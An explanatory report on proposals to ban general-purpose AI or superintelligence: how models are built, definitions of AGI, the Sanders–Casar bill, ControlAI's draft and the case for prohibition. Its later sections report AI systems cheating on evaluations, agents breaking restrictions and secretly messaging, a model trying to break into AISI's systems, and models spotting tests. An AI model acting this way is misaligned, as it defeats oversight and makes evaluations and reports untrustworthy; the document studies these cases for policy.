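# Banning general-purpose AI, and whether the law could restrict its applications instead

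## What general-purpose AI is, and where a law could stop it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence, such as ChatGPT and its rivals, that can do many different tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. Almost a billion people were using such systems in daily life by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban its further development, or at least the step from today's systems to ones that match or outdo people. Others reply that nobody can say which ideas such a ban would cover. They want the law to restrict harmful applications, meaning particular uses in particular settings, rather than the technology itself. Much of the dispute depends on how these systems are made, because legislators could regulate something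 different at each stage of production.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

Every general-purpose AI system is built around a model, a neural network whose millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To build a model, researchers first choose a design. Most leading models use the transformer, a type of network that picks out which parts of the input matter most to the rest. Workers then collect and clean the training data, which for the largest models includes a huge number of examples from across the internet.

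In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs this material through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why training on one simple task produces such broad competence. The software hides words in a passage, the network guesses them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make better guesses more likely. To guess well across arbitrary text, the network has to build an internal representation of how words and facts are related, which it can then use to translate, summarise or write code.

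The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Finally, developers release the model through a website, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or as an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run or alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one costs far less.

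Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a small family of tasks. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), a commentary from the research institute Brookings, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. The model takes fixed inputs and outputs a single prediction, and it is hard to imagine anyone using it for medical advice. Developers usually rebuild such a model from scratch to give it a new task. A general-purpose model needs only some further training or a well-worded instruction, and the person who adapts it doesn't need to know how it was built. Wang and Barocas point out that the original builders also don't need to know what the adapted version is for.

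The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, or design new peptides. Yet people often cite programs that predict protein shapes as the model case of useful narrow AI. A law that banned only general-purpose AI would have to settle whether the ban covered AlphaFold.

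### General, human-level and superhuman

How many things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is general-purpose AI in the plain sense. It could write on almost any subject, process images and debug code, and people could call it general without thinking it equal to a competent adult.

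Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people at most intellectual work. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for blocking the development of such systems, objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. It proposes instead to define AGI as a single system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People dispute whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Researchers have not agreed on either.

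Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work. No agreed example exists, but a system that could run a drug company's entire research programme better than its whole staff would qualify. Definitions differ in ways that would matter in court. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. The campaigners behind the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence define it as outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). A machine that beat every individual at most tasks but could not match a firm of ten thousand people might be illegal under a law using the campaigners' definition but legal under one using DeepMind's.

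These definitions matter in practice because a ban on human-level AI would begin with a dispute over whether the models of late 2026 already qualify. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI announced a proposed proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The company said that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Astra's results are uneven, however, and it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench.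 Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### Five points where a law can act

Legislators can target research and ideas, inputs such as chips, the trained model's capabilities, its release, or its use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model just described, is the example throughout.

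The methods used to build Astra existed before it did. One of them trains a model by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI brought it to market in September 2024 with o1, and Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others soon copied the approach. A law aimed at research would forbid people to develop or publish such methods, or to pursue a stated goal such as superintelligence. It would treat the methods as precursors, restricted because they lead towards the forbidden system. This kind of rule would apply at an earlier stage than any other. But methods are dual use, meaning that they serve harmless purposes as well as harmful ones. The transformer, for example, also greatly improved machine translation and speech recognition. The European Union's AI Act largely avoids regulating at this stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Aspen Digital's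 *Lineage Entries* reproduce, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market.

Regulators can observe the inputs to AI, such as chips, more easily than the ideas behind it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for making a pause enforceable, lists export controls on chips, production quotas, checks on buyers, and licences. Companies that rent out computing power could carry out much of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to make them verify their customers, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. A regulator could also have capped Astra's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations OpenAI used to train it, measured in FLOP. Such a cap is attractive because it applies before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but for the same reason it may catch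 harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

After training, a model can be tested, and a capability-based rule would make the result the legal trigger, whatever anyone meant to use the model for. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one such test. The institute built a simulated company network, had its security design reviewed, left no deliberate way in, switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them attack. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Under a capability-based rule, OpenAI might have to lock the model away or delete it after a result like this. Timing is a problem for such a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*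 that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, just when they are hardest to detect. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Release is a separate decision. OpenAI could keep Astra for its own staff, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish the weights. These options differ greatly because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A rule on release might allow OpenAI to offer Astra as an online service but forbid it to publish the weights. Such a rule would do little about what the company does with the model internally, which is what outsiders can see least.

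The last of the five points where a law could intervene is use. A personnel department could have Astra score job applications or summarise interviewers' notes, while an applicant could have it polish a cover letter. A use-based rule would regulate the scoring, for example by requiring an audit for bias, and would apply equally to a rival model or a simple narrow program. Wang and Barocas favour this approach because a children's story and a legal brief raise quite different worries, even when one model writes both. It is the least intrusive option for researchers, but it does nothing about dangers that appear before any customer has used the model, such as the theft of its weights.

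Some proposals don't fit any of these points exactly. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as companies, for example once their yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount, and oversee their conduct as a whole.

Legislators must also decide how strict the law should be. A prohibition forbids an activity until the law changes or a stated condition holds. A pause halts the activity temporarily, until a set date or until something such as new safety rules is in place. A licensing system allows the activity only for those a regulator has approved in advance. A restriction on use lets developers build and sell the model but bars or limits certain applications. The AI Civil Rights Act proposed in the United States is an example of a restriction on use, since it would forbid decision-making software that discriminates on protected characteristics.

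Proposals with conditions attached are harder to place in these categories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That sounds like a licence, which a developer can earn by showing that its own system is safe, but no single company can meet the Statement's conditions of scientific consensus and public support.

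### Calls to stop, from 2000 to 2025

Much of the present argument took shape before any of these models existed. In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, including intelligent machines that he thought possible by 2030. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and did not oppose technology in general. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require neither. Small groups could therefore do enormous damage with knowledge alone, and what they made might copy itself. He thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat, and concluded that the only remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of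 knowledge".

Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. He acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Inspectors can verify that a country has given something up only to the extent that they can tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and companies were developing these technologies for ordinary commercial reasons.

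In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real, but he thought that giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was untenable too, because the field had grown out of a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry, and many teams were pursuing it with different aims. He argued that a broad ban would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. He did support "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that engineers should not build devices able to reproduce themselves in the natural environment.

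So the two men disagreed less about the danger than about how much of the technology to give up. Neither view fully fits AI as it has developed. Joy expected that no one would need large facilities, but training a leading model takes a vast stock of chips, which an inspector can count and which would be hard to hide underground. His description does fit copying a finished model. Kurzweil's remedy needs a dangerous feature that engineers can name in advance and leave out, such as self-replication in nanotechnology. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose model, whose abilities all come out of the same training.

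The first widely signed demand aimed at the current kind of AI came in March 2023, a little over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The letter expressly did not call for a pause on AI development in general. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, but developers went on training larger models. The letter included no measure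 of power that a laboratory could use to tell whether its next model fell under the pause.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute launched on 22 October 2025, had a narrower target and no end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures. In 2026 legislators began to write prohibitions into bills.

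## What the proposed bans would forbid

People who want a ban define the forbidden system in different ways. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and an American bill define it by comparison with humans. A British draft bill defines it by the harm it could do, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists traits that he considers dangerous in combination. Both bills also restrict precursors, and those restrictions would affect developers first, because developers build systems with the listed abilities well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the campaign had reached lawmakers in the United States and Britain by early September 2026.

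### The 2025 Statement and its two conditions

The Statement is the shortest of the texts and has no enforcement mechanism. It would prohibit AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in".

The signatories did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Governments could appoint a panel to assess the science, as they did for climate change, but many of the leading AI researchers work for the companies that want to build the system, so the panel's conclusion might depend on who sat on it. Public support could be measured by a referendum, a series of opinion polls or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. A statute, unlike an open letter, would have to settle these details, because a company that believed both conditions had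 been met would need somebody to apply to.

The ban might also never end, because scientists won't agree that a superintelligence is controllable if nobody can make one that is. Stop AI, an American protest group whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices, demands a permanent ban with a lower threshold, human-level AI. A government that adopted this demand would have to decide immediately whether GPT-6 Astra counts as human-level, a question it could put off under the Statement.

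### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on large models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The wording of the main definition seems to have changed between those two dates. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A model that writes, translates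 and programs about as well as a competent adult arguably meets the first definition. To convict under the later one, a prosecutor would have to show that the model did better than people in more than half of the domains the court accepted.

A system would also be illegal if it met only the second part of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary gave overthrowing or undermining the United States government as an example of disempowerment.

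The bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to break into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any one of the six, even inside the company that built it. Because the bill bans possession, it would apply well beyond the large laboratories, to a university department or a hobbyist with a copy of an open-weight model that had one of the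 traits.

The pause, by contrast, would halt work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, whatever the system can do. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, so the threshold is roughly where the 2023 open letter wanted it, but now a laboratory could check whether a planned model would reach it. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules.

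After the pause, the bill would create a licensing system for AI below superintelligence. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department would also monitor leading systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department. The government would seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls.

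People who broke the prohibitions or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", a term their summary does not define. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that knew of a serious risk and carried on could therefore be guilty even if it did not want the forbidden ability.

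### The British draft

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the British Parliament. Section 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security by overpowering, replacing, evading or disabling certain state authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that wrote poor essays and couldn't diagnose common diseases would still qualify if it could stop those authorities from doing their jobs.

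By the time a system could do that, a prosecution might be beside the point, so the draft deals at length with what comes earlier. Section 5 requires the home secretary to name four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining or controlling enough money to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources;
- designing, making or procuring high-risk technology, including weapons.

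Each skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". A person may be involved, but only nominally, by supplying access and resources at the system's direction, or otherwise without real control over the important steps. This considerably narrows what the bans would cover. A model has the hacking skill if it can find a security flaw, write the attack and break in on its own, but not if it only explains a known flaw to a human hacker.

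Under section 7 of the draft, a person who intentionally develops a superintelligence or facilitates its development commits a crime. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, but possessing such a skill is not itself an offence. Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence available at the time. The home secretary may publish test methods and thresholds, whose results would be evidence of whether an improvement is material, but not conclusive.

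A London firm might train a model to attack banks' networks, with the banks' permission, so that they can repair the weaknesses it finds. The model would get better at entering systems by itself, and it would be just as good at entering them without permission. On a plain reading, the firm has set out to improve a precursor skill. It couldn't plead good intentions, because section 7 excludes a defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. A university also couldn't plead that the work was an adjunct to other research.

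A developer that never aimed at a precursor skill could still be guilty of recklessness. If its work has led to a material improvement, section 8 presumes a substantial risk. The prosecution must also show that the developer failed to consider the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. The developer can reduce its legal exposure by following precautions prescribed by the home secretary, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the forbidden behaviour. These precautions must also cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a precursor skill. Programming is the obvious example, since a model that writes better software will usually also be better at finding security flaws in it. If officials applied that requirement strictly, it would cover much of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

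The draft includes some checks on officials. Before making the rules, the home secretary must tell Parliament which dangers each precaution addresses and why the rules restrict no more than they need to. The home secretary must review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. But if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, section 29 would let the home secretary order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. The order could be renewed.

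The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines while the offence continued. The court would also have to order that the model's weights, training data and code be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. The draft applies the same penalties to people who pursue certain research goals, above all the automation of AI research, and it requires large suppliers of computing power to record who uses it. The offences do not cover work carried out wholly abroad. Parts of the text look unfinished. For instance, section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection only requires the home secretary to review the precautions, and the offence is two subsections later.

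### Aguirre's combination of traits

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to the phrase "human-level". He would instead bar systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy here is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without someone directing each one. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them.

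The proposal's attraction is that it would still allow systems that lack one of the three traits. A self-driving car acts autonomously and may drive better than most people, but it can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions and then waits for the next one may be both general and intelligent while having little autonomy. Aguirre would let developers keep building both, under rules that grow stricter as a system gains more of the traits. He wouldn't have to decide whether a machine had overtaken humanity in most domains. But all three traits come in degrees, and a court would need a cut-off for each. Aguirre partly addresses this by adding limits on computing power, which a regulator can measure more easily.

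### Five test cases

The proposals rely on three kinds of definition: a comparison with humans, a power to cause a stated harm, and a combination of traits. The table applies each to five systems. It leaves out the precursor rules, which produce different results.

| System | Comparison with humans (US bill, first part) | Power to cause a stated harm (ControlAI) | Combination of traits (Aguirre) |
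|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model now on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra | Disputed | Probably not, but hard to test | Probably, when it runs as an agent |
| A chess engine | No | No | No |
| A protein predictor | No | No | No |
| A large team of modest agents | Only if the team counts as one system | Yes, if the team counts as one system and could do the harm | Only if the team counts as one system |
| A model that is dangerous after cheap modification | Only if the law covers modification | Not before the modification | Not before it gains the missing trait |

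The comparison with humans is hardest to apply to the leading model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman thought might be AGI, on the day Sanders announced the bill. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman in court under the wording that Sanders and Casar published that day, but under the introduced wording the defence could answer with Astra's uneven test results. To settle the matter, both sides would need to know which humans the law means. Astra beats the average adult at most written tasks, but that doesn't show that it beats a specialist in each field, or a specialist who has a computer and a week to spare. The Statement at least specifies all humans. It is also unclear how a court should count domains. Counting mathematics and office work as one domain each would give them equal weight,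 although far more people do office work.

ControlAI's definition is clearer about what it forbids but harder to apply. Examination questions can show how a model compares with people, but nobody can test directly whether it would defeat the British armed forces. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the simulated company network. Its success there is good evidence of skill at breaking into companies, but much weaker evidence that it could keep the police and the intelligence services from functioning. The definition might also cover a narrow system that few people would call superintelligent, such as software that steers a swarm of attack drones and adapts to the defenders' actions, though ControlAI might well be content with that.

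The result of Aguirre's test depends on how the model is run. GPT-6.2 Astra has little autonomy in a chat window that waits for each question. The same model can work for hours when connected to a program that gives it tools and feeds its output back to it, and a competent engineer can write such a program quickly. If a law applied the test only to the product as sold, a company could sell the lawful chatbot and leave its customers to add the autonomy. If the law applied the test to what the model could do with such a program attached, most leading models would have all three traits to some degree, and the cut-offs would determine which ones were banned.

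Model modification is a problem for the other definitions too, because someone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards or train it a little further in a dangerous skill. Sanders and Casar's summary addressed this by including systems that somebody could "easily" modify. But what counts as easy is unclear, because a change that is easy for a well-funded laboratory may be impossible for a student, and because methods improve. A model that was lawful when released in March could become illegal in June if someone published a technique that made it easy to modify.

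A team of agents raises the question of what counts as one system. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an incident, made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and together broke the company's restrictions on them. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Each agent in such a group could be less capable than an office worker even if the group can outwork a large firm. A law that tests agents individually would then miss the group, while one that tests the group has to define what joins its members, whether common ownership, a shared message board or a common goal. Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor ControlAI's draft gives a rule for this. The gap would be easier to fill in ControlAI's draft, because it defines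 an AI system as anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify, which is wide enough to include a group. The gap is more serious in Aguirre's essay, which refers to a single system.

Chess engines and protein predictors are easy to classify except under the precursor bans. A chess engine has none of the listed traits, unless "modify its own functions" includes ordinary learning from its own games. A poker program is more likely to be covered, because bluffing is deceiving humans. A protein predictor might help somebody redesign a toxin, which could count as help with a biological weapon under the American bill, even though the program is narrow and most of its users are looking for medicines. The British draft would not cover the protein predictor, because it does nothing independently. But the draft might cover an automated trading program, since one that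 earns steady profits without supervision controls financial assets and could pay for staff and computers. Each list could therefore cover some narrow software that its drafters probably didn't have in mind. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". The pause would indeed not apply to most medical software, which developers train with far less than the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the precursor ban has no compute threshold.

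### Whether the bills would outlaw models already in use

Schlangen argues in Reason that Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today, judging by the sponsors' own description of it. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on their own list of precursors, any one of which would make a system illegal.

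Evidence from the simulated network supports Schlangen's claim about hacking. The claim about automated research is slightly more open to argument. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in a period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the speed-up. People could dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but as Schlangen notes, the bill also covers systems that "automate" it, with no qualifier.

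This makes the bill's title misleading, because a voter who heard of a ban on superintelligence would hardly expect it to make a current subscription service illegal, or to expose its provider to a "corporate death penalty". The bill's reach may be deliberate rather than a drafting error, since Sanders and Casar think that current models are already out of control and want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The British draft would instead penalise material improvement, so OpenAI could go on selling its existing model, barring an emergency order, but might commit an offence by training a successor that was better at hacking. ControlAI's approach avoids sudden withdrawals but leaves in place whatever dangers the existing models pose.

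Schlangen also complains that the American bill is unclear. It uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, once, without defining it. Critics also say that terms such as "superintelligence" are too vague for criminal law. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, replies that laws often use categories that need expert judgment. They do, and some of those laws carry long prison sentences. American drug law, for example, treats some substances as illegal if they are substantially similar to a banned drug, and juries hear from chemists who disagree about the similarity.

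Yampolskiy's reply is more convincing for some parts of the bills than for others. Chemists may disagree about a particular substance, but they agree on what a molecular structure is and how to determine it. Evaluators are in a similar position when they judge whether a new model is meaningfully better than the last one at breaking into networks, the kind of question they would have to answer under section 13 of the British draft. They can run both models against the same target and count the successes. They have no comparable test for "exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains". Experts who have seen the same results for Astra disagree about whether it is AGI, and more testing wouldn't resolve this because they use the term differently. "Could lead to superintelligence" is even harder to apply, since it requires a forecast about a system that nobody has built. American courts can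 strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and this phrase looks the most vulnerable to such a challenge. The list of six traits helps if the courts treat it as complete.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In Britain, Parliament set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills without government sponsorship share a few Fridays each year, and most run out of time. Parliament might also vote on different wording from ControlAI's, since the member who presents a bill can change a campaign group's draft beforehand and other members can amend it later.

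The American bill is before the Senate as S. 5493. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress and that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some people who want strict regulation also have reservations. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause, even one of several years, might be necessary, but that a permanent and unilateral ban went too far.

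The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. It would drop the comparison with humans and the other precursors. Its drafters would have to write the definition that the present bill lacks, and decide how much of the research a person must do for the law not to treat it as automated.

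## The case for prohibiting development

All of these proposals, including Casar's narrower bill, depend on much the same argument for acting before anybody uses the system. It has five premises:

1. AI at or above human level across most domains may arrive soon.
2. Nobody can yet show that such a system would stay under human control.
3. Loss of control could be global and irreversible.
4. The danger can arise during training or testing, before anyone applies the system to anything.
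5. Developers in a race will not stop unless somebody makes them.

The conclusion is that governments should forbid development until somebody can show that the AI can be controlled. The first three premises describe a danger, and the last two explain why milder remedies would fail. If the fourth premise were false, a law could let companies build what they liked and regulate only what they released, and if the fifth were false, governments could rely on the companies to hold back. The argument supports a conditional prohibition like the one in the 2025 Statement. It does not justify keeping the ban after control has been shown, which the American bill would do.

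The argument doesn't depend on the danger being certain. Suppose somebody sees an even chance of human-level AI within ten years, a one-in-five chance that its makers would then lose control, and a one-in-five chance that the loss would be irreversible. These made-up figures multiply to a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster. Somebody who put each of the last two at one in a hundred would get one in 20,000. Yoshua Bengio argues in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence of safety before they stop worrying. He accepts that this caution may mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later".

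### How soon human-level AI might arrive

Bengio defends the first premise without predicting a date. He argues that nobody can rule out an early arrival and that laws and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waited for certainty would act too late. He also thinks AI could become dangerous before it matched people at everything, because it would only have to match the best AI researchers. Its owner could then run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop to develop the next model, and this work might take AI from human level to superintelligence in months.

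Events since 2024 have made the premise more plausible. Bengio conceded that year that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people, and suggested that the missing step was to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that September. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and according to OpenAI it used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

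Sceptics can reply that a computer can check the answers in such tests, so developers can train a model for that kind of task. Nobody can check so quickly whether a manager has run a hospital department well. Astra's low score on AutomationBench suggests that it still does some practical work poorly. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon match people in most domains, but it is a weaker reply to Bengio's point about AI research, because many results in that field are easy to check. For example, developers can run a test to see whether a change to the training code has improved the model.

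Others think the companies talk about superintelligence mainly to impress investors. Jon Bateman put this to Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. Soares replied that the institute had worked on the problem since before those companies existed. That is evidence that Soares is sincere, but not that the companies are. The test results are a better answer because they don't depend on anyone's motives.

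### Whether anyone can show control

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), base the second premise on how developers make these systems. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Soares, describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted". Bridge engineers choose every part and can calculate the load the bridge will bear, whereas AI developers let a training algorithm set a model's weights. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the group behind the British draft bill, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

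Developers therefore have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour in the situations they think to test. Anthony Aguirre compares the problem to that of a psychopath who knows how people are supposed to behave and behaves that way when it is useful. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an AI system reliably value what people care about.

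Bengio explains why better safety instructions may not be enough. People write these instructions in ordinary language, so they have more than one possible reading. If an AI system can easily achieve its main goal without violating any reading, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a solution that satisfies both the goal and the instructions, much as a company's lawyers look for a way to raise profits within the letter of the law. A more capable system searches better, so it is more likely to find a reading that its makers didn't intend.

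Researchers can measure a mild form of this by counting how often agents break the rules of a task to finish it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

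Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of about 14% for one of them, GPT-5.4. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. In one case, staff had mistakenly made an exercise impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

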